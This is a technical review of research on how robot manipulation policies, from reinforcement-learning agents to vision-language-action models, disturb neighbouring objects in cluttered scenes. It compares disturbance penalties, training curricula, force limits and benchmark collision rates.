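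Ni and colleagues describe such behaviour as a poor local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves even though a very different one would score much higher. They attribute it to early training, when the robot moves almost at random and bumps into many objects. The penalties for these collisions cancel the only rewards it gets at that stage, which are for getting closer to the target.

A smaller penalty didn't solve the problem either. In a single early run with $\lambda = 1$, where 0.2 m of displacement subtracts 0.2 points, success in the tuning kitchens was 28.2%, compared with 57.9% without the penalty. Clean success fell from 15.8% to 9.4%. For a robot that almost never completes the task, even a small expected penalty can outweigh the expected reward for trying.

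### Disturbance as a constraint

Another approach is to set a limit on disturbance and let the training algorithm find the coefficient. Ni and colleagues tested a standard method of this kind, PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO with an adjustable penalty. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected discounted displacement, the problem is:

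$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \leq 0$$

To solve it, the algorithm searches for:

$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$$

In practice, training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty and adjusting $\lambda$ according to how far the policy exceeds the limit. Researchers have since applied constrained training to VLA policies.

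PPO-Lagrangian reached 30.8% success and 15.2% clean success at its better setting. This improved on using the fixed penalty from the start, but the clean success rate was only about half that of the first baseline.

The limit of zero may be part of the problem. The previous formula sums discounted distances, which can't be negative, so the policy meets the limit only if it never disturbs anything. Every episode with a disturbance therefore raises $\lambda$, and no episode can lower it. The penalty then grows while the robot is still learning to steer its arm. A limit above zero might have worked better, because $\lambda$ could then fall whenever the robot stayed below the limit.

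### Adding the penalty later

The method that worked has two stages. The robot first trains for 20 million frames on the original reward and learns to complete the task, though with collisions. It then trains for another 25 million frames with the penalty added, for the same total of 45 million frames.

Policies trained this way succeeded in 80.1% of episodes and cleanly in 46.5%:

| Training | Success rate | Clean success rate | Clean share |
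|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline, rerun without penalty | 61.7% | 29.8% | 48% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, better setting | 30.8% | 15.2% | 49% |
| Penalty after 20 million frames | 80.1% | 46.5% | 58% |

The first row makes the penalty's effect look larger than it is, because Ni and colleagues also improved the policy. They gave it a larger visual network and trained it to make predictions alongside the task. These changes raised the success rate a great deal even without a penalty, though the clean share stayed a little below half. The two-stage method raised clean success by about ten percentage points over their best policies with these changes but no penalty.

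The arithmetic for the robot that stopped early may also explain why the order matters. If a robot already completes four deliveries in five, carrying the target earns 8 points on average. Subtracting the assumed 4.5 points for displaced objects leaves 3.5, so delivering still earns more than not delivering, and the robot can recover up to 4.5 points by moving more carefully.

The success rate fell when the penalty was introduced, then recovered. In the first version of the experiment, it ended three points higher than before the penalty, at 85.4%. Some of that gain could be due to the additional training, but avoiding objects can also help a robot finish its task. On their project page, Ni and colleagues show an episode in which the robot has to bring an apple from a stove burner to a chair. The baseline disturbs chairs and other objects on the way and fails, while their own policy completes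 the task without disturbing anything. In another episode, a robot has to bring a mug to a shelf but gets stuck against a stool. The videos are selected examples, so we can't infer from them how often disturbances cause failures.

The first version also reported higher main results, 85.6% success and 50.2% clean success, but these came from a single run per setting. Averaged over five seeds, success was about five points lower and clean success about four points lower.

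The results also depended heavily on the kitchens. In the five tuning kitchens, two-stage policies succeeded in 78.5% of episodes, almost as often as in the test kitchens, but they succeeded cleanly in only 29.7%, compared with 46.5% in the test kitchens. Each set has only five kitchens, so a few cramped layouts could make a large difference. The gap of about 17 points is larger than the ten-point gain from the penalty, and there is little reason to expect a rate close to 46.5% in a real home.

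### Learning to predict disturbance

During both stages, the policy also learned to predict which actions would disturb something. Ni and colleagues attached a small network to the policy's memory, a list of 512 numbers that summarizes what the robot has observed so far. For each of the 21 actions, the network estimates the probability that total displacement will grow by at least a millimetre. After the robot acts, the simulator provides the correct answer for the action taken.

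To make good predictions, the network needs information about where nearby objects are. Training therefore pushes the policy to keep this information in its memory, where the policy can also use it to choose actions. Since the correct answers are needed only during training, the finished policy could in principle run on a robot that has no record of every object's position.

One difficulty is that a network could be right most of the time by always predicting "no disturbance", since most actions are harmless. Ni and colleagues used focal loss, which gives less weight to easy cases. If $p$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer, the loss is:

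$$-0.5\,(1-p)^2\log p$$

The factor $(1-p)^2$ is 0.25 when the network assigns the correct answer a probability of 50%, and 0.0025 when it assigns 95%. The many harmless movements through empty air therefore contribute very little, and the network learns mainly from cases that are hard to predict.

Ni and colleagues compared this with two general-purpose prediction tasks that don't mention disturbance. One, inverse dynamics, is to work out which action led from one observation to the next. The other, CPC|A, is to recognize which future observation will follow from a series of actions. All the policies in this comparison trained in two stages with the penalty, and the tests used familiar kinds of object in unseen kitchens:

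| Prediction task | Success rate | Clean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CPC\|A | 79.6% | 47.5% |
| Inverse dynamics | 80.9% | 48.8% |
| Disturbance | 81.7% | 49.4% |

Predicting disturbance gave the highest clean success, but it beat inverse dynamics by only 0.6 points, a very small lead with five runs per method. In the early single runs, adding any of the three prediction tasks raised success by more than ten points over the same policy without one, so having a prediction task seems to matter more than which one it is.

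In the first version, Ni and colleagues also used the predictions while running the trained policy, to make it less likely to choose actions that would disturb something. The clean success rate stayed at 50.2%, and the average displacement fell only from 23.1 cm to 21.4 cm. They suggest that planning several steps ahead might help more. A prediction about the next action alone may come too late if the arm is already wedged between two bottles.

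### What remained unsolved

Even with the best method, the robot failed the task in about 20% of episodes, and in about another 34% it completed the task but disturbed something.

The test of the method was also easy in some respects. Ni and colleagues tried it on one task in one simulator, where the robot picks up objects with a kind of magnet and receives depth images without noise. Real depth cameras are less accurate. *Object Manipulation via Visual Target Localization* (2022) trained a robot in the same simulated kitchens to bring one object to another, then added realistic noise to the depth images during testing, which cut both the success rate and the clean success rate by nearly half. That policy had to find the objects itself, though, so noise may have hurt it more than it would hurt a robot that receives their coordinates.

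The reward in that experiment still had no term for displacing other objects. It included a penalty of 0.03 points for a failed action. The robot would presumably incur this penalty when an obstacle blocked its way, but not when it pushed the obstacle aside. Even with perfect outlines of the objects it had to find, the policy succeeded in 59.6% of episodes and succeeded without disturbing other objects in 31.0% of episodes, about the same as the first ArmPointNav baseline.

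*A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* (2022) tested whether a robot does better if it learns more about its surroundings. During training, the simulator produced a scene graph, which lists objects, their positions and relations such as "the apple is on the table". The policy learned to match its memory at each moment to the right graph among many similar ones. It trained for 90 million steps in 10,000 computer-generated houses and then attempted ArmPointNav in the original kitchens, using only colour images.

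Training with scene graphs raised success by 3.3 points and clean success by 2.4, compared with the same policy trained without them. Most of the improvement was therefore in clean successes, even though the extra training signal didn't penalize disturbance. The gain was much smaller than the ten points Ni and colleagues got from their two-stage penalty, although differences in the robots' cameras and training houses limit the comparison.

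## Grasping and pushing in dense clutter

A careful robot can usually get a pot out of a kitchen without touching the toaster, but in a packed bin it may be unable to reach its target without disturbing other objects. If eight blocks surround the target so tightly that no gripper finger fits between them, the robot has to move at least one block or give up. In such cases, it is useful to measure how far the neighbouring objects move and how hard the robot hits them, and to ask whether it could have disturbed them less.

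### Pushing on purpose

Contact can help a robot that knows only roughly where things are. Dogar and Srinivasa built a planner around this idea in *A Framework for Push-Grasping in Clutter* (2011). In a push-grasp, the hand pushes the object as part of the grasp, so a mug a centimetre to the left of its estimated position can still slide between the fingers. Zeng, Song and colleagues write in *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that push-grasping reduces the uncertainty of the grasp, and that the planner also has a separate sweeping movement for dealing with obstacles.

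Engineers wrote most of these rules by hand. In *When Does Touch Matter?*, Jiang, Dominguez and Seita (2026) note that planners based on mechanics make the consequences of contact explicit, but depend on object shapes, friction and contact models. These are hard to estimate when the camera sees only part of a crowded scene. With an explicit prediction, an engineer could in principle limit how far a glass slides, but the glass could slide further if the friction estimate is wrong.

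### Rewards for moving objects

Zeng and colleagues replaced most of the hand-written rules with trial and error. Their robot works on a square of table about 45 cm wide and uses a fixed camera to build a height map, an image that records the colour and height of every 2 mm square. The robot can push 10 cm in a straight line with its gripper closed or grasp from above, each in 16 orientations. Two neural networks estimate the discounted future reward for all 1.6 million combinations of action, place and orientation, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate.

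Zeng and colleagues give the robot 1 point for a successful grasp and 0.5 points for a push that changes the height map by more than a threshold, whether or not the push makes a later grasp easier. Their abstract mentions only the rewards from successful grasps, however, and *DexSinGrasp* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as relying solely on them.

A short calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Zeng and colleagues discount future rewards by half at each step. Suppose that the future is worth $V$ whichever action the robot takes now, and that a grasp would succeed with probability $p$. The two actions are then worth:

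$$Q_{\text{push}} = 0.5 + 0.5V, \qquad Q_{\text{grasp}} = p + 0.5V$$

The robot should therefore push whenever a grasp has less than a 50% chance of succeeding, even if the push is useless. A robot that only pushed blocks would earn $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$ point, the same as a robot that made one successful grasp and then stopped.

Any change above the threshold earns the same reward, whether the push scatters ten blocks or shifts one. A push too gentle to reach the threshold earns nothing. Zeng and colleagues therefore rewarded displacing objects, which Ni and colleagues penalized.

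This was reasonable for their task because the robot had to clear the whole table, so every block was eventually a target, and toy blocks don't break. They also found that pushing let the robot grasp objects in more situations, sometimes by breaking up a cluster through a chain of collisions. The same reward would be a poor choice for a robot that has to fetch one glass from a full cupboard.

Xu and colleagues did train a robot to fetch a single target, with a multi-fingered hand and between four and eight blocks around the target. Their reward includes a term for separating the target from its neighbours:

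$$r^S = 50 \min_i \lVert p^{\text{target}} - p_i \rVert_2$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of neighbour $i$. The robot's reward at each step increases with the distance between the target and the nearest other block. If distances are in metres, as they appear to be, an extra 4 cm of separation adds 2 points per step. The two terms for bringing the target to its goal together add at most 1.9 points per step. Because only the nearest neighbour counts, the robot gains little by moving just one block when there are blocks on all sides of the target.

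The distance is three-dimensional, so the robot can also earn this reward by lifting the target instead of pushing. Lifting it 20 cm clear of its nearest neighbour earns 10 points per step. The term therefore favours pushing mainly while the target is stuck. But no part of the reward limits how far the neighbours move or penalizes knocking them over.

In dense arrangements, with the blocks packed closely around the target, the policy was very successful. Each success rate in the table comes from 100 simulated episodes, and the number of steps is an average over successful episodes:

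| Method | 4 neighbours | 6 neighbours | 8 neighbours | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping only | 66% | 40% | 10% | 185 |
| Separating first, then grasping | 77% | 76% | 64% | 183 |
| Both in one policy | 98% | 99% | 97% | 114 |

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the separation reward because Xu and colleagues trained the grasping-only policy with a single object on the table, not in clutter. A policy trained among the same blocks without the separation reward would have been a better baseline.

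Xu and colleagues report only success rates and step counts, so we don't know how much the blocks moved. The combined policy may well have moved them less than the two-stage one, because it could grasp as soon as there was room, while the two-stage policy first had to push the blocks until they were on average 16 cm from the target. But the combined policy also learned to flick blocks with its fingers, rub them with its palm and vibrate its hand to destabilize them, which might be fine for blocks but not for fragile objects such as wine glasses.

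### Choosing a push by predicting its result

A robot can also predict the result of each push before making it, an approach known as visual foresight. *Efficiently Manipulating Clutter via Learning and Search-Based Reasoning* (Huang, 2025) describes a network that takes an image of the scene, divided into its objects, and predicts how each object will shift and turn. The software then moves the pieces of the image to show how the scene should look after the push. Huang reports that the method predicts where objects end up with over 90% accuracy.

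To retrieve a target, the planner uses these predictions to compare whole sequences of pushes. Its search method, Monte Carlo tree search, devotes most of its computation to the sequences that look most promising so far. The robot retrieved the target every time in a set of difficult arrangements where simpler rules had performed poorly.

Such a planner predicts where every object will go, so an engineer could protect the neighbours by adding a penalty for each centimetre that a non-target object moves, or by ruling out any push that shifts a particular glass. Huang instead compared methods mainly by completion rate, number of actions and time. Fewer pushes probably mean less movement overall, but one push through the middle of a pile can cause more movement than two pushes at its edge.

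### Penalizing movement in a pile

Wada, James and Davison (2022) designed *SafePicking* to minimize the movement of neighbouring objects when a robot pulls a partly buried target out of a pile with a single grasp. A fixed rule places the suction cup at the centre of the target's visible surface, and the learned policy controls only what happens after the cup is attached.

They distinguish two kinds of damage. When the robot removes the target, objects resting on it can fall and objects in its way can slide. A fall can break something, while sliding spreads the pile and makes the next task harder. The penalty covers both by summing the distances that all non-target objects move, similar to the total that Ni and colleagues used.

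At each step, the hand can move 5 cm either way or stay put along each of three axes, and can turn 22.5 degrees either way or not at all about each of three rotation axes. This gives $3^6 = 729$ possible actions. The policy chooses among them using a height map and the estimated position and orientation of each object.

Wada and colleagues tested it on 600 simulated piles that it hadn't seen in training. Besides the summed movement, they added up each object's highest speed, which mainly reflects falls. Lower is better for both:

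| Method | Summed movement | Summed top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct motion to a resting position | 0.701 | 1.919 |
| Straight up | 0.578 | 1.624 |
| Collision-avoiding planner | 0.520 | 1.643 |
| Learned policy | 0.465 | 1.419 |

The learned policy moved other objects about a third less than the direct motion did, and about 11% less than RRT-Connect, a standard collision-avoiding planner.

That planner searches for a path that touches nothing, and it does well when one exists. When none exists, it may fall back on the direct motion, which pushes through the pile. It treats every collision as equally forbidden, so it has no basis for choosing to nudge a cereal box over collapsing the pile. A penalty on object movement does rank these options, which is a big advantage in dense clutter, where there is often no collision-free path.

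The information about objects also helped. The full policy scored 0.465 on summed movement, compared with 0.507 for a version with only the height map. The camera can't see the hidden parts of a pile, but once the software recognizes a drill and estimates its position, it can fill in the rest of the drill's shape. When Wada and colleagues added errors to the position estimates, the planner's score worsened from 0.520 to 0.532, while the full policy's didn't change.

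Even so, 0.465 is a lot of movement. Wada and colleagues don't give units, but if the figure is in metres, as elsewhere in the paper, the other objects moved by a total of about 46 cm per pile. Some of this was surely unavoidable, since a box that leans on the target will fall whichever way the robot removes the target. The researchers don't estimate the smallest movement possible in each pile, so we can't tell how close the policy came to it.

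They also report no success rate for the extraction. The reward they describe consists only of the penalty, and one of the 729 actions is to stay still, so a robot could avoid the penalty by never moving. Presumably the set-up forces the hand to leave the pile, but without a success rate we can't check whether the gentler movements ever failed to free the target.

### Hand poses that avoid contact

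A multi-fingered hand can fit around an object in many more ways than a suction cup or a two-finger gripper can. *CADGrasp* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this flexibility to look for a pose that holds the target without colliding with anything else. This is partly to protect the grasp itself, because a hand that bumps into a neighbouring object may push the target out of place.

Their method first predicts a surface that runs midway between the hand and the nearby objects, like a border between two territories. It also predicts where the thumb and the other fingers should touch the target. A network learns to do this from successful simulated grasps and then needs only a single camera view. In a second step, an optimizer adjusts the wrist and finger joints to reach the contact points while keeping the hand on its own side of the border. The collision term is:

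$$E_p = \frac{1}{|P_h|}\sum_{p \in P_h} \max\left(0,\; -\frac{p-p^*}{\lVert p-p^*\rVert}\cdot \mathbf{n}\right)$$

Here $P_h$ is a set of points on the hand, $p^*$ is the point on the border nearest to $p$, and $\mathbf{n}$ is the direction perpendicular to the border there. A point on the correct side adds nothing. Dividing by $\lVert p-p^*\rVert$ removes the distance, so the term measures how much of the hand is on the wrong side rather than how deep it goes. A fingertip that intrudes by 1 mm is penalized about as much as one that intrudes by 2 cm.

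The border covers a cube 20 cm wide around the grasp, and the optimizer applies it to the final pose of the hand. The forearm can still hit something outside the cube, and the target can still drag a neighbour along as it leaves the pile.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with DexGraspNet 2.0, which predicts hand poses directly from the camera's data. In dense scenes of 8 to 11 objects, their method succeeded more often on one set of objects (86.5% of grasps against 83.3%) but less often on another (79.3% against 81.5%). In loose scenes with one or two objects, it led on both sets, by 6.2 and 2.2 percentage points. More of the improvement probably comes from placing the fingers better on the target than from avoiding neighbouring objects, because a lead that came mainly from avoidance should have been largest in the dense scenes.

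Zhang and colleagues don't report how far neighbours moved in simulation. Besides grasp success, they report how deeply the planned hand pose overlaps with objects, but only for the loose scenes, where there is at most one neighbour to hit. They also didn't test the method without the collision term, so we don't know how avoiding contact affected grasp success.

### Limits on closeness and force

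When a target lies under other objects, a robot hand can't reach it without touching them. In *ClutterDexGrasp*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) let the hand move neighbouring objects aside and tried to make it do so gently. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy that had exact information about the objects from the simulator. They then trained a student policy to imitate the teacher using only a 3D point cloud from one camera.

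The teacher's reward falls if the hand gets close to a non-target object:

$$r = \left(c_1 r_{\text{grasp}} + c_2 r_{\text{pos}}\right)\left(1 - e^{-\alpha d_{\min}}\right)$$

The first bracket contains the rewards for grasping and approaching the target, with weights $c_1$ and $c_2$. In the second, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the hand and any non-target object so far in the episode, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the penalty fades with distance. If $\alpha$ were 50 per metre (an invented value), the policy would receive 92% of the reward when $d_{\min}$ was 5 cm and 39% when it was 1 cm.

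Multiplying the reward, instead of subtracting a penalty, keeps the total for a clumsy attempt from falling below zero as long as the first bracket is positive. This gives the robot less reason to stop early, as many of Ni and colleagues' policies did.

$d_{\min}$ can only shrink during an episode, so once the hand has passed within a centimetre of one bottle, it can pass just as close to five others without further penalty. The term also measures closeness rather than movement, so the robot loses as much reward for reaching past a bottle as for knocking it over from the same distance.

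Chen and colleagues trained the teacher in three stages, starting with single objects and then moving to clutter, with the closeness term. When they skipped the first stage, the policy never succeeded. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' policies for randomly arranged blocks averaged 33% when trained from scratch and 95% when the number and variety of blocks increased gradually. Both results fit the pattern from the kitchen experiments, in which the robot had to master the task before it could learn to be careful, although here the clutter itself also added difficulty.

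The third stage is a safety curriculum that tightens the limit on contact force as the policy improves. The limit starts at 200 in the simulator's units and drops by 5 whenever the success rate is high enough, to a minimum of 50. If a fingertip exceeds the limit, the robot loses reward and the episode ends.

This training nearly halved the average peak force, from 80.6 to 43.2, while success fell only slightly, from 88.9% to 87.0%. Chen and colleagues state that both success rates come from objects unseen in training, but averaging their separate results for such objects over all the test scenes gives about 89% for the teacher. The same calculation for the training objects gives 87.0%. The two policies may therefore have been tested on different objects, and the safety curriculum may have reduced success by less than 1.9 points, or by more.

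Information about neighbouring objects also reduced force. When Chen and colleagues hid the distances to non-target objects from the policy, its success rate stayed about the same, but it often reached straight down through the clutter and pressed harder. With this information, it tended to move aside the objects covering the target and approach from an angle. This comparison, which they made before the safety stage, suggests that a policy with enough information can be gentler without succeeding less often.

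But a small force can still move an object a long way. A 300-gram glass on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.3 starts to slide at about 0.9 newtons. If the simulator's units are newtons, the strictest limit is more than fifty times that, so the hand could push the glass off the table without exceeding it. The limit also covers force in only one direction at each fingertip, and applies equally to squeezing the target and shoving a neighbour. It mainly discourages the jabbing and poking that Chen and colleagues saw in the policy without safety training. They don't report how far neighbours moved.

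Jiang and colleagues limit force in the robot's controller instead of the reward. Their policies learn from 320 human demonstrations, with no term for neighbours, and a compliant controller lets the hand give way when it meets resistance. Once the hand has come to rest against an obstacle, the force on it is:

$$F = K_p\,\lVert x_{\text{des}} - x \rVert$$

Here $x_{\text{des}}$ is the position the policy commands, $x$ is the hand's actual position and $K_p$ is the controller's stiffness. A soft controller therefore presses only lightly against a heavy box, but it can still slide a light cup all the way to the commanded position. Jiang and colleagues used this controller for every policy they compared in their main experiments, so the results don't show how much it protected neighbouring objects.

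In these experiments on a real robot, adding touch and force readings to vision raised grasp success from 14 to 24 out of 25 trials. The only simulated result is for Jiang and colleagues' reproduction of the student policy from *ClutterDexGrasp*. It succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, while Chen and colleagues reported between 73.5% and 90.8% for the original, depending on the clutter and the objects. The reproduction represented the scene differently, so the lower figure doesn't refute the original, but success rates in clutter clearly depend a lot on the set-up.

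Jiang and colleagues write that a hand must secure its target "without destabilizing the scene", but their success test checks only whether the hand grasped, lifted and kept hold of the right object.

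## Vision-language-action policies on cluttered surfaces

A desk or kitchen counter, unlike a packed bin, usually has a clear path to the target. VLA policies often hit other objects anyway, even though the demonstrators they learn from usually hit nothing.

### How a policy that copies demonstrations comes to hit things

Many demonstrations are recorded in tidy scenes, where the arm can go straight to its target, so they contain no examples of detours around obstacles. Cui and colleagues trained π0.5 and another VLA policy, OpenVLA-OFT, on demonstrations without obstacles and then tested them among obstacles. Collisions ended 60% of the episodes for π0.5 and 64% for OpenVLA-OFT. Without any training on the benchmark, the figures were 76% and 80%, so training reduced them by only 16 percentage points for each policy.

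A policy may also misjudge distances. Most VLA policies receive colour images, in which a small bottle near the camera can look much like a large one further back. The network has to infer depth from cues such as shadows or the difference between two camera views. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) used a separate vision-language model to mask out everything irrelevant to the task, then gave the policy depth-based images instead of colour ones. On a real robot, both steps made the policy more reliable in clutter. Masking may help the policy find its target, but it also hides the neighbouring objects, so the policy can't steer around them.

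Some collisions happen because the robot reaches for the wrong object. Behaviour cloning, as Vo and colleagues write it, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,q,\tau,l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid o, q, l)\right]$$

where $o$ stands for the camera images, $q$ for the robot's joint readings, $l$ for the instruction and $\tau$ for the recorded sequence of movements. Suppose that every training scene contains only the object that the instruction names. The images alone then determine what to pick up, and a policy that ignores $l$ can score as well as one that uses it.

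Vo and colleagues put a single object on a table and asked the robot for a different one, for example mustard when there was only ketchup. The robot should have done nothing. Three VLA policies, including π0 and π0.5, picked up the object anyway, often in more than 75% of attempts.

A policy can also learn where an object usually is instead of what it looks like. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, to grasp one of five objects in a simulator. The policy succeeded in 90% of episodes when each object stayed within its own region of 4 by 6 cm, but in 2% when objects could be anywhere on the table, even after 100,000 demonstrations.

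They then trained it with each object in three of five regions and tested it with the object in one of the other two. Success fell from 44% to zero, although the policy had seen every object and every region. The robot still grasped something in 31% of these episodes, presumably the wrong object in most of them. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that policies can still grasp but no longer select the right object. That fits this test better than the one with fully random positions, where the robot grasped anything in only 12% of episodes. In most of the failures they inspected, the hand moved smoothly and without hesitation to a seemingly arbitrary place. On a crowded table, such a movement could easily knock something over.

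The compounding errors of behaviour cloning can also lead to collisions, and may start with the gripper just nudging its target. Demonstrations from a motion planner make this worse in one respect, because if the planner never bumps into anything, its demonstrations don't show how to recover from a bump.

### Household objects in random places

In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli and colleagues measured how often VLA policies touch objects that are not part of their task. They used SIMPLER, a simulator that combines backgrounds from real scenes with realistically textured objects and robot arms. Its developers found that policies' results in the simulator correlate highly with their results in the matching real scenes. The robot had to pick up a can, move one object next to another, stack cubes, or put a spoon, a carrot or an eggplant in the right place.

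They added between one and 12 objects from a set of 61 household items to each scene, at random positions. They discarded scenes in which other objects hid more than half of the target. They scored each scene for visual clutter, based on how much colour, contrast and orientation vary across the image. The score includes a view from above, because a camera at the robot's position misses objects behind other objects. They then sampled 6,000 scenes evenly across the range of scores, from sparse to crowded.

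Depending on the policy, the robot touched an added object in 59% to 87% of episodes. No policy had a clean success rate above about 10%. Two of the five policies were trained on only some of the tasks and attempted only those. The other three succeeded in 59% to 74% of episodes in the original scenes. With the added objects, they succeeded in 24% to 48% of episodes, and cleanly in 8% to 10%.

Under this contact rule, successful episodes were almost as likely to include a collision as failed ones. For the three policies that attempted every task, the published rates imply collisions in 65% to 80% of successes and 69% to 95% of failures. Many of these contacts were probably light touches that didn't interfere with the task, though some must have moved objects.

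The results for partly hidden targets contain a misprint. The paper splits each policy's success rate into successes with and without something hiding part of the target, and for four policies the two parts add up to the total, apart from rounding. For OpenVLA, the total is 0.262 and the part without occlusion is 0.170, so the part with occlusion must be 0.092, but the paper prints 0.920. Because the parts add up to the total, they are shares of all episodes, not success rates within each group, so a low figure for partly hidden targets may partly reflect how few such scenes there were.

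Policies sometimes confused objects that didn't look alike. One robot grasped a blue, box-shaped can of Spam instead of a green, cylindrical can of 7UP. In some of π0's failures, the gripper never came within half a metre of the target, which Rasouli and colleagues take as a sign that this policy often misidentifies objects.

### Obstacles in the robot's path

In those scenes, many of the added objects may have been nowhere near the robot's route. In RoboPRO, Li and colleagues place obstacles in the way. They take a standard demonstration of each task, work out the space the movement sweeps through, and sample obstacle positions inside it. About 70% of the obstacles are tall, such as bottles and plant pots, and the rest are short, such as staplers. All obstacles are at least 5 cm apart.

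The benchmark has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in an office, a study and two kitchens. Sixty need a single skill, such as putting a mouse on a pad, and 20 combine two to four skills, such as opening a cabinet, taking something out and closing it again. For each task, a motion planner produced 100 demonstrations with no obstacles and 100 with six to 15. The policies therefore learned from 8,000 examples of avoiding obstacles.

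Even so, clutter caused many more disturbances. The ranges cover three VLA policies, π0, π0.5 and X-VLA:

| | Without obstacles | With obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50–70% | 40–61% |
| Clean success rate | 47–66% | 28–48% |
| Episodes in which another object moved | 3% | 27–37% |
| Episodes with a hard push on furniture | 7–12% | 6–12% |

Success fell by 9 to 13 percentage points and clean success by 18 to 23, so the ordinary success rate reflected only about half of the loss. Almost all the extra collisions involved movable objects. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the robot knocked down a bottle with the object it was holding. A path wide enough for an empty gripper may be too narrow for one holding a box.

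In the kitchen with a refrigerator and deep cabinets, only 51% to 60% of successes in clutter were clean, compared with 74% to 89% in the other three rooms. The cabinets may leave less room for the arm, but the tasks also differed between rooms, which could explain some of the gap.

Most of the harm came with the first six obstacles. From zero to six obstacles, the clean success rate fell by 16 percentage points for π0.5 and 21 for X-VLA, and the collision rate roughly tripled. From six to 15, the collision rate rose only slightly, to 37% and 38%. Each policy ran only 160 episodes at each density, too few to measure small differences, and Li and colleagues didn't test between one and five obstacles. In *Distracted Robot*, success stopped falling after about five added objects, which suggests a similar plateau.

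The plateau is surprising. A yes-or-no collision flag can't count a second collision in the same episode, so some flattening is inevitable, but the flag alone doesn't explain it. Suppose that the collision rate is 30% with six obstacles and that the robot hits each obstacle independently with the same probability $p$. Then:

$$1-(1-p)^6 = 0.30 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.058, \qquad 1-(1-p)^{15} \approx 0.59$$

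With 15 obstacles, the expected collision rate was about 59% of episodes, far higher than the actual rate. The actual rate was probably lower because collisions are concentrated in episodes where the arm goes badly off course. In those episodes it hits something whether there are six obstacles or 15, and in the rest it may avoid all of them.

Collisions were also more closely linked to failure in RoboPRO than in *Distracted Robot*. With obstacles present, the robot collided in 21% to 30% of successful episodes and 45% to 58% of failed ones. RoboPRO does not count light touches, so the collisions it does count are more likely to affect the task or to happen after something else has gone wrong.

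### Longer tasks

π0.5's collision rate rose from 19% on single-skill tasks to 32% on multi-step tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to failed episodes. The share of episodes that succeeded with a collision was 9% for both kinds of task, while the share that failed with a collision rose from 10% to 23%. Their explanation is that errors build up from step to step until the robot is in a situation unlike its training data, where it fails the task and stops avoiding obstacles.

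But the constant 9% is misleading, because multi-step tasks have fewer successes. The published averages imply a success rate of about 71% on single-skill tasks and 50% on multi-step tasks. Dividing by these rates gives:

| | Single-skill tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that included a collision | 13% | 18% |
| Failures that included a collision | 35% | 46% |

So collisions also became more common in successful episodes. If both percentages had stayed at their single-skill values, the collision rate would have risen only to about 24%, so more frequent failure accounts for roughly a third of the increase. The rest arose because successful and failed episodes were both more likely to include a collision, as we would expect if the arm spends longer moving among obstacles.

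These figures also don't establish that the robots drifted off course before the collisions. A robot may knock a bottle into its target and fail as a result. To tell which came first, researchers would have to record when each collision happened and whether the robot was still on course at that moment.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a broader set of hazards, including heat. Across four policies, 15% to 37% of episodes were unsafe failures and 6% to 12% were unsafe successes. However, these policies failed in about half of their episodes or more, so there were also more failures that could be unsafe.

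### Reworded instructions

The wording of instructions also affects collisions, though less than clutter does. Li and colleagues rewrote RoboPRO's instructions so that the robot had to infer what they meant, for example by calling bread "the baked item" or by mentioning other objects on the table. Success fell by 6 to 8 points and the collision rate rose by 1 to 5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that a policy that misunderstands which object is meant may also touch things it shouldn't.

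Changes to the objects had a similar effect on collisions. When Li and colleagues introduced unfamiliar targets, obstacles and surface textures, success rates hardly changed, but the collision rate rose from 27% to 32% for π0 and from 24% to 27% for π0.5. Misunderstood instructions can't explain that increase. A policy may recognize its target from the instruction and still misjudge the size of an obstacle it has never seen.

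Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *VLA-Arena* that policies were relatively robust to changes in wording and more vulnerable to changes in the image, the opposite of RoboPRO's result. Differences in the changes tested probably explain much of the disagreement. VLA-Arena replaces individual words with close relatives, such as "apple" with "eating apple", which is far milder than rewriting the sentence. Its visual changes include moving the camera, whereas RoboPRO only shifts the image by up to five pixels, blurs it slightly or changes the lighting. VLA-Arena's comparison covers only success, so it doesn't show how these changes affect collisions.

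### Clean and cluttered training scenes

If tidy demonstrations are part of the problem, cluttered demonstrations should help. Li and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 on different parts of RoboPRO's data and running each version on the same 12 tasks. The first three sets in the table each contain 8,000 demonstrations, and the full set contains 16,000. The last column is the clean share, calculated from the two before it:

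| Training scenes | Success without obstacles | Success with obstacles | Clean success with obstacles | Clean share with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without obstacles | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% | 66% |
| With obstacles | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% | 69% |
| Half of each | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% | 72% |
| Full set | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% | 66% |

Training only among obstacles produced a clean success rate of 38.3%, compared with 15.8% for training only without them. That difference is much too large to be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that training only among obstacles also beat mixed training sets because the policy didn't have to learn both detours and the direct movements used on empty tables. That may be right, but with 240 episodes per condition, the margin over the mixed sets is small enough that it could be chance.

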